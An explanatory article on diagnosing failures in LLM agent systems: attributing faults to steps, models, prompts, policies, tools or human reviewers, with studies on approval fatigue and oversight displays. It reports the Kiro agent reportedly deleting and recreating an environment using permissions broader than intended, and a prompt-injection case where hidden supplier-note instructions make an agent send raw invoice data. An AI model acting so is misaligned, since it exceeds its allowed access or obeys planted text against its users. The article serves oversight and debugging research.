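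A model that names the wrong step may still have information about the right one in its activations. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on labelled runs to score each step from a model's activations, then tested them on 63 short and 28 long runs from Who&When.

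The classifiers were usually much more accurate than the models' own answers. With the best of three prompting methods, Qwen 7B named the right step in 14.3% of the short runs and 7.1% of the long ones. A classifier using the model's activations found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs and 28.6% of the long ones.

Zheng and colleagues then examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one part of the text to another. Just before a model answers, some heads focus on the faulty step, while others have the most influence on which step number the model writes. The researchers took a vote among the heads that locate the step and fed the result into those that influence the answer, a technique they call grafting. Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 30.2% on the short runs and 10.7% on the long ones. The researchers conclude that the models already had much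 of the information, but it did not reach their answers.

The comparison favours the classifiers because they were trained on labelled examples and the models were not. A classifier can learn regularities in the benchmark, such as where in a run mistakes usually occur. Even using the activations of a model with half a billion parameters, a classifier identified the right step in 36.5% of short runs, and so small a model is unlikely to have understood what had gone wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, also found that activations only partly distinguish the steps where failures begin from other steps.

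Strong models may have less need for such techniques. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the same short test runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the long ones. Both beat every classifier. Outsiders cannot read these models' activations, so the study does not show whether the activations also contain information missing from the models' answers.

### How far can the labels be trusted?

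All these scores measure agreement with somebody's label. In and colleagues asked three experts to read 289 failed runs independently and mark every step they thought helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. The experts often had different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, if a team of agents can answer a question either by searching the web or by writing a program, only an expert who expects a search will see the decision to write code as a mistake.

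Those experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which leaves more room for disagreement than choosing one. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one step and one component. Before they discussed their choices, their agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for components, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People seem to agree more on the kind of failure. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on software tasks into categories and reached 0.93 on a similar scale.

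In and colleagues argue that language models only look bad at failure attribution because benchmarks accept a single answer. They have a point, since Who&When counts a model as wrong if it picks a step that one expert in three would also have picked. In their tests, models did far better than chance when scored on how well they ranked all the steps the experts had marked. But a model that matches the experts can still miss the step whose correction would have saved the run, and the experts can miss it too.

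Some runs have no single decisive error. Suppose an agent has to add up two invoices and misreads both. Correcting only one figure still leaves the total wrong, so neither mistake meets the definition of a decisive error. Rafi and colleagues allow for this by defining the target as the smallest set of steps that, if corrected together, would make the run succeed. Here, that set contains both mistakes. In their experiments, however, they look for a single step because the benchmark's labels contain only one.

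The agent may also have been unable to do the task from the start, in which case no particular step is to blame. *Before the Fall* identifies such cases by comparing the chance of failure after the first few steps of a run with the chance of failure from the beginning. If the agent fails nearly every time it starts afresh, its early steps did not make failure much more likely.

A label made by reading the log is a prediction that correcting the step would have made the run succeed, and usually nobody has checked. *Who&When Pro* avoids this by creating failures on purpose. The researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly, introduced an error and let the agents carry on, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on 300 of these and found the right step in 80.3%. Reading the whole log at once found it in 69.7%, compared with 17.9% of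 Who&When's runs with the same model. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from better labels, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones and the two sets of runs differ in length and the tasks they cover.

### From a team to a single agent

Nearly all of this research concerns teams of agents. The definition of a decisive error applies unchanged to a single agent, since it refers only to steps. But the part of the task that models do best is naming the responsible agent, which is pointless when there is only one.

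The messages between agents in a team also help trace an error. In the film example, one agent passed a table to another, so anyone could compare what the second agent received with what it produced. A single agent sends no such messages, so its log shows the order of events but not which earlier results each action used.

TraceElephant offers a little evidence on how much this matters. It includes 44 failed runs by SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, and treats its planning and its use of tools as separate components. With the full trace, Chen and colleagues' diagnosing agent found the right step in 29.6% of these runs, close to its 31% for each of the two team systems. A model shown one step at a time found the right step in only 6.8% of SWE-Agent's runs, compared with 21–22% of the teams' runs. With so few runs, these figures are only a rough guide.

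Even a perfect method would identify only the step that went wrong, not its cause. In the headphones run, it would report that the agent opened the wrong order in step 2. The list of purchases put the newer order at the top, so the agent may have taken "the second pair" to mean the second line of the list. It may instead have understood the buyer correctly but confused the two dates, or a line in the prompt may have told it to deal with the oldest order first. All three would produce the same tool call. In the original refund case, the method would identify the request for $180, which the manager had already found in the accounts on 15 April.

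## How can a failure be assigned to the model, the prompt, the written policy or the tool?

In an end-to-end agent, a search for the faulty step nearly always ends at something the model wrote, because the model writes every tool call and every reply. But the model works from a context that other parts of the system supply. Leaving chance aside, the refund request is

$$a_2 = LM_m(c_2), \qquad c_2 = H(\text{written policy},\ \text{tool results},\ \text{messages}),$$

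where $m$ is the model and $H$ the harness. A fault in $m$, in $H$ or in anything that $H$ passes on can produce the same $a_2$.

Wang and colleagues state the step-based definition of a fault in their survey but criticise it as too narrow, partly because a run depends heavily on prompts written before it starts. Suppose an update on 10 April made the shop's harness leave today's date out of the prompt. Every later run would contain the fault before its first step. Replacing the refund request with a refusal would correct one run, but the next late request would be just as likely to end in a payment.

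To find the faulty component, engineers can check the record of the run against rules, or they can change one component and run the agent again.

### Checking a run against rules

AgentRx, a diagnostic tool from Microsoft Research, takes in the descriptions of an agent's tools, the written policy if there is one, and the record of a failed run. A language model turns this material into constraints, conditions that a correct run should satisfy (Barke, Goyal et al., *AGENTRX*, 2026). Some constraints come from the tool descriptions and the policy. Others, such as a requirement that the agent's message agree with an earlier tool result, come from the run itself.

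Each constraint $C$ has a guard $G_C$, which determines when it applies, and an assertion $\Phi_C$, which must then be true. At step $k$, the result is

$$\text{EVAL}_C(k) = \begin{cases} \text{skip} & \text{if } G_C(k) = 0, \\ \Phi_C(k) & \text{if } G_C(k) = 1. \end{cases}$$

For the shop, the guard could be "the agent calls the refund tool", and the assertion could be "delivery was no more than 30 days ago". The check would skip the first and third passes and report a violation on the second, with the purchase record as evidence.

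Ordinary code checks constraints on exact values, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. The software logs each violation with its step number and the evidence. A language model acting as a judge then reads the run and the log, identifies the first step from which the run never recovered, and chooses one of nine causes. The judge can disregard a violation that the rest of the run explains.

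In one of Barke and colleagues' cases, a customer-service agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx generated a constraint called TSHIRT_COUNT_MATCHES, which recounted the options in the tool's reply and compared the total with the agent's figure. They did not match, so AgentRx logged a violation with the part of the run that contradicted the agent. The judge also has a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each cause. In this case, the answer is yes to all three questions for "misinterpretation of tool output": whether the agent had received a relevant result, whether it drew a conclusion from it, and whether that conclusion contradicts the result.

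The lookup probably didn't fail, since the reply contained what the agent needed to count correctly. This evidence doesn't establish why the model miscounted, though. A different model might have counted correctly, but so might the same model if the tool had returned a total along with the list.

| AgentRx category | What happened |
|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skipped a required action or added an unplanned one |
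| Invention of new information | The agent relied on a fact that had no source, or changed or left out a real one |
| Invalid invocation | The agent wrote a malformed tool call |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from a tool's reply |
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent misunderstood what the user wanted |
| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacked a piece of information that it needed |
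| Intent not supported | No available tool could do what the user asked |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or an access restriction blocked the agent |
| System failure | The agent could not reach a tool or service |

Only the categories in the last three rows clearly suggest a cause other than the model. They accounted for 8% of failures in a simulated shop, 14% in a system that handles faults in cloud services, and 30% in web and file tasks, where sites often blocked the agent. The share of failures that could plausibly be due to the model therefore depends a good deal on where the agent works.

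People apply these categories consistently. Three annotators labelled the same 30 runs, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.89 out of 1.

### How often does the method name the right cause?

Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced AgentRx together with 115 hand-labelled failed runs. On these runs, AgentRx located the failure at the right step 23.6 percentage points more often than a language model given only a prompt, and was 22.9% better at naming the cause.

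The benchmark has since grown to 170 runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named the right cause. The last column shows the score from always naming the most common cause in that setting.

| Setting | Runs | Judge alone | Best AgentRx version | Commonest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop | 39 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 33.3% |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 58.7% | 65.9% | 33.3% |
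| Web and file tasks | 44 | 35.6% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Mixed tasks from older benchmarks | 45 | 46.7% | 59.3% | 33.3% |

In the shop and on the web tasks, the judge alone did about as well as always guessing the same cause. The violation log and checklist added 7 to 16 points, but the table slightly overstates these gains because the researchers tried several versions of AgentRx and the best one varied by setting. Even the best version named the wrong cause in more than half of the shop's failed runs.

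With the log and the checklist together, the judge recognised every case in the shop in which the agent had misread a tool's reply. It also recognised 61% of the cases in which the agent had misunderstood the customer's aim, compared with 6% when it had only the checklist. But it never identified missing information, which was the most common cause of failure there. Constraints can easily compare two things in the record, but they are much less able to detect a question the agent should have asked.

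Generating the constraints also costs money. Barke and colleagues put the cost per run at 5 cents for the judge alone and 18 cents for a cheaper version of AgentRx that writes all its constraints at once.

### Faults that the rules cannot reveal

Two of AgentRx's wrong diagnoses show how a log of real violations can mislead. In one of the cloud incidents, a database query failed because of a problem with the service's endpoint, so the right label was "system failure". But most of the logged checks concerned the agent's choice of query and server cluster, which drew attention to the agent's call instead. In a web task, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned around it. The judge focused on step 51, where a safety filter blocked a message as a result of that mistake, and chose "guardrails triggered".

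A more basic limit is that the method judges correctness by the written policy and the tool descriptions, so it can't check whether those are themselves correct. If the shop's policy doesn't say whether its 30 days are business days, the model that writes the constraints has to pick a meaning. If it picks calendar days, the log will record that the agent broke a rule, even though the problem is the policy's ambiguity.

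An outdated policy in the prompt causes a similar problem. Suppose the harness inserted last year's policy, which had a 60-day limit, and AgentRx reads this year's version from the shop's files. The log will show a violation of the 30-day rule, even though the agent obeyed the only rule it had. The manager would discover the mix-up only by comparing the file with the stored prompt.

A wrong tool result may produce no violation. If the order lookup returns the date of the address edit instead of the delivery date, the order looks recent enough and the refund passes the check. Someone would find the error only by comparing the record with an outside source, such as the courier's receipt.

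### One failure under two taxonomies

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes differently, into ten types. Four concern reasoning: the agent used misleading or invalid context, lacked context, overlooked context it had, or ignored an instruction. Three concern control flow: the agent stopped too early, carried on after finishing, or repeated itself. The other three concern actions: the agent acted against its own reasoning, called a tool incorrectly, or hit an error while a tool was running.

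The program AgentScope converts an agent's run into a graph that links steps to the later steps that depend on them. It checks for each type of failure separately, with its own prompt and its own selection of evidence, and keeps every candidate failure it finds. After these checks, a language model chooses the candidate whose consequences best explain the bad outcome.

Applying both sets of definitions to versions of the refund case gives roughly the following labels.

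| What went wrong | Barke and colleagues | Bi and colleagues | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote "42 days" and paid anyway | Instruction or plan adherence failure | Ignored instruction, or action against reasoning | Model |
| The model overlooked the delivery date | Misinterpretation of tool output | Overlooked context | Model |
| The harness left out today's date | Under-specified user intent | Lacking context | Harness |
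| The harness inserted last year's policy | No clear match | Misleading context | Harness |
| The lookup returned the wrong date | No clear match | Misleading context | Tool |
| The policy did not define "days" | No clear match | No clear match | Written policy |

The missing date fits Barke and colleagues' categories poorly. Under their checklist, a run counts as "under-specified user intent" if a necessary fact was absent from everything the agent had and the agent went ahead without it. This run meets both conditions, although a buyer wouldn't be expected to tell the shop the date. Bi and colleagues distinguish information that never reached the model from information that the model overlooked, which comes much closer to separating a faulty prompt from a faulty model. However, their "misleading context" covers both the old policy and the wrong delivery date, which need repairs to different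 components.

Some taxonomies assign responsibility by design. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, sorts failures from about 10,000 runs and ties each type to a skill the agent lacks, such as correcting itself or following a policy. This suits developers who want to train a better model, but it would not help a shop with a broken lookup tool. Google Cloud's *Analyze evaluation results and failure clusters* is more useful for the shop because it has separate categories for how the agent calls a tool, how it handles the reply, and how good the tool is. Microsoft's guidance on sorting failed evaluations adds the possibility that the evaluation may have marked an acceptable run as a failure.

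Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on faults with known causes by inserting errors that made successful runs fail. Its accuracy on these runs ranged from 28% to 54%. The cause of an ordinary failure isn't known in advance, so a label is only someone's interpretation of the record. Running the agent again is a way to test that interpretation.

### Changing one component and running again

In a rerun test, an engineer restores the agent to a saved point, changes only one thing and lets the agent continue. The shop's manager could rerun the case four times from the point before the second pass: once with today's date added to the prompt, once with "calendar days" written into the policy, once with the lookup returning the courier's date, and once with a different model.

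*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates a version of this for teams of agents. A language model divides a failed run into trials, each starting when the team makes a new plan. For each trial, the model proposes a suspected error and writes a correction, either a revised plan or a clearer instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent. The software restores the state just before the suspected error, inserts the correction and reruns the agents three times.

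The suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the correction in at least two reruns, the suspicion is partly validated if those reruns got noticeably further through the task, and refuted if they did not. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Tasks | Corrections tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
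|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (general questions, all levels) | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA (easiest level only) | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Reruns refuted one suspected cause of failure on a question about passenger numbers on a Florida railway. The diagnosing model had attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. In the reruns, the agent followed a correction to open the file and failed as before.

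One inconclusive case involved a link at the bottom of a long article. The correction told the browsing agent to jump to the end of the page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. Ma and colleagues later added a scroll-to-bottom tool and improved the agent's handling of PDFs. DoVer's corrections then solved this case and two others that had been inconclusive. The corrected instruction could not be properly tested while the tool was missing. An engineer would also have to run the new tool with the old instruction to find out whether the tool alone would have been enough.

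DoVer changes only the coordinating agent's messages, not models or tools. A validated correction therefore shows that a better message would have rescued the run, but not that the original message was at fault. Ma and colleagues also found that several corrections could each rescue the same failed run. In the refund case, adding today's date to the prompt might stop the payment, and so might using a stronger model that notices the date is missing and asks for it.

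Lucky reruns are a problem here too, as they were for AgenTracer's automatic labels. DoVer's criteria compare the corrected reruns with the original failure, and not with fresh runs that have no correction. If the agents would succeed in 30% of reruns anyway, a useless correction has a 22% chance of being followed by at least two successes in three:

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 0.22.$$

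### Why a rerun may not repeat the original run

A rerun requires more than a transcript. Ma and colleagues could not use the published logs of the benchmarks they worked with, which contained only the agents' messages, so they had to run the tasks again with software that saved the full state at every step, including what the browsing agent had open.

Even with the full state, a language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in the next. Setting the temperature to zero removes this deliberate randomness by making the model take the highest-scoring token every time, but it also changes the agent. If the shop normally runs its agent at a higher temperature, the manager can't learn from a single run at zero how often customers receive a wrong payment.

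The output can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Companies that host models usually process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The effect on a token's score is tiny, but if "refund" and "refuse" have nearly equal scores, it can change which one ranks higher. Once one token differs, the rest of the text may differ too.

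The model may also have changed. If a shop rents its model, the supplier can update or withdraw it. Suppose the manager adds the date to the prompt in May and the agent now refuses to pay. The new line may have worked, or the supplier may have improved the model since April. Running both the old and new prompts in May would help to separate these explanations. If the agent doesn't pay with the old prompt either, the refusal can't be attributed to the new line.

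Finally, the agent's actions have changed the outside world. The payment has gone out, the purchase record is now marked "refunded", and the buyer has received a message. The shop can rerun the case on a copy of its database from 14 April, if it has one. Otherwise, the harness can answer each tool call with the reply it recorded in the original run. This works only if the agent makes the same calls. A corrected agent might request the courier's receipt, for which the harness has no recorded reply.

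### Two repairs that overlap

Because single reruns are unreliable, engineers usually compare success rates over many cases. Suppose the shop tries a new prompt and a new model, separately and together, on its refund requests.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60% | 80% |
| New prompt | 80% | 82% |

Repairing either the prompt or the model alone removes 20 points of the shop's failures, but repairing both removes 22, not 40. Someone who tested only one of them would conclude that it accounted for 20 points.

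The new prompt and the new model mostly fix the same failures. If we assume for simplicity that neither repair breaks a case that used to work, and that together they fix whatever either would fix alone, the 40 failures in every 100 requests divide as follows. Either repair would fix 18, only the new prompt would fix 2, only the new model would fix another 2, and neither would fix the remaining 18. The 18 failures that either repair would fix can't be blamed on the prompt or the model alone, because they occurred where the old model needed more help than the old prompt gave it.

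One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what each repair adds over every order in which the shop could introduce them. The prompt adds 20 points if it comes before the new model and 2 if it comes after, so its share is

$$\phi_{\text{prompt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(82 - 80) = 11.$$

The model's share is also 11, and the shares add up to the full 22 points. The division is fair in that it treats the two repairs alike, but no actual decision would gain the shop 11 points. Whichever repair it makes first will bring 20 points, and the other will then bring 2. If a new prompt takes an afternoon to write and a new model costs thousands of dollars a month, the shop should change the prompt and probably keep its current model.

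Repairs can also depend on each other, as with DoVer's instruction to jump to the end of a page. If the run succeeds only with both the instruction and the tool, testing one change at a time would wrongly suggest that neither contributed to the failure.

All of these comparisons take many runs. Statisticians often ask for a test that would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time if the versions were equally good, and would detect a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

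$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 80 runs per version, or 320 for all four cells of the table. Distinguishing 80% from 82% takes about 6,000 per version, so a shop that made 80 runs of each could not tell whether the second repair had any effect. The runs should also cover different requests, since 80 reruns of the headphones case would show only how the agent handles that buyer.

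### A successful repair and the origin of the fault

A large effect is much easier to confirm than a small one. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes an open-source tool that searches the records of deployed agents for recurring failures, then looks for their causes in a snapshot of the code that was running. In a test with 32 replayed sessions, an agent had bypassed seat selection in 15 and left out dietary preferences in 7. After developers changed the prompt, those numbers fell to 2 and 0. If the change had no effect and the sessions were independent, a gap as large as that between 15 and 2 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

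The new prompt almost certainly worked, but that doesn't establish that the old one was defective. The old prompt may have been clear enough about seat selection for most models, in which case the developers compensated for a weakness in this model. Or the booking tool may have been at fault for accepting a booking without a seat. Making the tool reject such bookings might have fixed the problem just as well, and a developer who tried that first could have concluded that the tool was at fault.

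Many developers can improve an agent enough for their purposes without knowing where its faults began. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, for example, recommends repeating a cycle of testing and improvement until the agent meets its quality targets. The origin of a fault matters more when another agent uses the same faulty component, or when a shop and its supplier disagree about who should pay for the failure.

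In the refund case, the refund tool could block the payment by rejecting any order more than 30 days past delivery, based on the courier's date. This check would work whether the model had misread the record, the harness had left out the date or the policy was outdated, so the manager could not tell from its success which of these had happened.

A better way to find where a failure came from is to restore an earlier version that worked. Suppose the agent reliably refused late requests until the harness update of 10 April. The manager could run the case several times with each harness, keeping the model, the policy and the tools the same. If the agent refuses with the old harness and pays with the new one, the update introduced the failure. The manager might still want to know why the model guessed the date instead of asking for it.

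## When does the fault lie with the human reviewer?

The manager can rerun every other possible source of the failure from a saved point, but not the payments clerk. If the shop's software recorded only the clerk's name, the time and the word "approved" for the $180 refund, the manager can't tell from that record whether the clerk overlooked a plain warning or had no way of noticing anything wrong.

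### Three ways to contribute to a wrong payment

A reviewer can approve an error that is visible on the screen, approve an action without seeing what it is based on, or give the agent wrong information.

| The clerk's part | In the refund case | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a visible error | The screen gave the delivery date, today's date and the 30-day limit | The screen exactly as it appeared, and the times at which it opened and the clerk clicked |
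| Approved without seeing the basis | The screen gave only the buyer's name and the amount | The same, plus the model's full prompt, to show what the screen left out |
| Gave wrong information | The agent asked whether the parcel had arrived in the past 30 days, and the clerk answered "yes" | The question, the records the clerk could consult, the answer, and the prompt the model received afterwards |

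If the clerk gave a wrong answer, the model may have worked correctly, since it should pay when a parcel has arrived within 30 days. The clerk may not have been careless either. If the order lookup tool showed the clerk 20 March, the date of the address edit, as the delivery date, the tool is at fault.

Review times can show that a clerk didn't read the screen, since nobody reads a purchase record in one second, but they can't show that a slower clerk did. A clerk who read everything and decided to be generous also leaves the same record as one who missed the date, unless the form has a field for the reason.

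The trace must also link the approval to the exact call that ran. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an approval screen show the actual tool, file and recipient instead of the agent's paraphrase. The software should check again if any of these change after the review. If the clerk approved $18 and the harness paid $180, the clerk did nothing wrong.

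### Errors in plain view

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. If two requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8%, more than these users do. To judge reviewers, one has to give them some requests known to be bad.

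Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Although the command was visible on the screen, only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the other 86% approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check.

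Reviewers find other errors only if they look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people an agent to write code for six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a written requirement but passed the checks provided. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, and they could find the defect by reading or testing the code. They repaired 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

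Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they repaired it, so the clerk's assurance that the dates had looked fine would be weak evidence. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although the repair itself accounts for some of the difference. After seeing how their first three solutions had fared, they repaired 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. Practice may explain part of that rise, but a shop could easily try similar feedback by telling its clerks which approvals turned out to be wrong.

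### What the approval screen leaves out

Hossain and colleagues describe a case in which reading the request more carefully would not help the reviewer. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the tool and the recipient, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

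The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Gap in points | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 | 23.4 s |
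| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 | 33.2 s |

The gap between the approval rates for legitimate and unsafe requests measures how well the reviewers told them apart. It would be zero for a reviewer who approved everything or decided by tossing a coin.

Volunteers given the full log approved unsafe requests at a rate 22.5 percentage points lower than those given the short description, so much of the problem with the short description was missing information. But volunteers who had all the facts still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. Organising those facts around the consequence may reduce unsafe approvals further, though the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction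 of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Rated workload rose from 27.3 with the short description to 44.3 with the full log. The full log also took 22 seconds longer per request, which would add about 75 minutes a day for a clerk who handles 200 requests.

Even with the barest screen, these volunteers refused a much larger share of unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed in many ways, but it probably matters a good deal that the volunteers had nothing to do but review and that every second request was unsafe, while the testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. A clerk who sees one late refund a week is more like the testers.

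A longer record of an agent's steps isn't always more useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the agent had added only two. In the last study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident than with the old display. Those who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the agent's reasonable process. The researchers warn that listing an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability".

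Sometimes a reviewer can't see the agent's approval requests. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) describes a person who ran the agent OpenClaw on a machine without a display. The approval dialogs never appeared, so the user kept a browser window open elsewhere to authorise each step by hand.

### Drifting away from a running agent

Some reviewers supervise a whole run instead of approving a single action. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors and eleven switched to other work while they waited, so at least nine did both at different times. Seven turned to their phones or social media. Watching occasionally helped, as when one person saw an agent searching the wrong folder and stopped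 it. But most found the running record hard to follow, and one without a technical background said, "I basically trust it." Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported that time and fatigue affect how closely they monitor an agent.

Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made without instruction and suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people each did one task with the panel and one without it. With the panel, the share of waiting time they spent on other browser tabs fell from 35% to 13%, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Six people noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Pu and colleagues did not count how many errors people caught or missed, so their results can't show that people who stayed on the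 agent's tab were better supervisors.

### Choices the agent made unasked

A reviewer who stays involved may still not know which of the agent's choices to question. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a class visit to an aquarium. The agent assumes that all the pupils live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website, finds that it matches and lets the agent buy the tickets, but then has to pay a surcharge at the door for pupils from out of state.

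In their experiment, 48 people estimated an effect in a set of data before and after seeing what they understood to be an AI agent's analysis. Each person saw a single analysis for one question, and either three or nine defensible analyses for another. The researchers measured how far a displayed result $r$ moved a person's estimate $b$:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}}{r - b_{\text{before}}}.$$

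Someone who expects an effect of 2, sees a result of 10 and settles on 8 has given that result a weight of 0.75.

Showing alternatives lowered the weight people gave to extreme results by 0.28. People also took 138 seconds longer, and two ratings of mental load rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points on nine-point scales. People rarely thought of alternatives unaided, and only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis when asked what they would try next. The single analysis always gave the highest or lowest result in the set, so alternatives would probably help less when the agent's result is typical.

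In the shop, a similar display could show that the refund is due if the 30 days are business days but not if they are calendar days. Without it, a clerk who approves the payment may accept one reading of the policy without knowing that the agent had to choose.

An agent can also ask about such choices before it acts. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), people using an assistant that regularly asked them design questions made about three times as many decisions as people using Claude Code. But a person's wrong answer can lead an agent that relies on it to make mistakes.

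### A wrong answer to a driverless car

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car with nobody aboard came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

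The assistant gave the car wrong information, but the reason is unclear. The question had two parts, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The preliminary account also does not describe what the assistant could see. The assistant made a plain mistake if the picture clearly showed the flashing lights, but lacked the basis for an answer if the picture was blurred, out of date or taken from a bad angle.

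The car's behavior also needs explaining. The NTSB describes remote assistance as "information or advice", and the driving system is meant to work without human intervention in the areas and conditions it was designed for. The car had stopped before anyone advised it to. Investigators would need to know whether its cameras still detected the stop arms after the assistant's reply and, if so, why it drove on.

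Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet nevertheless titled its article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB account, published in March, confirms that the assistant answered wrongly, but investigators had not yet determined the probable cause at that point.

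### Permission granted in advance

A person can also approve an agent's actions in advance, without seeing them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

Broad access is central to a dispute over a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system used by customers had been down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* recounts that Kiro had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026), which relays the same report, Kiro usually needs two people's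 approval to deploy changes. This time it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions, and a configuration error had made its access broader than intended.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. The company argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual work. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

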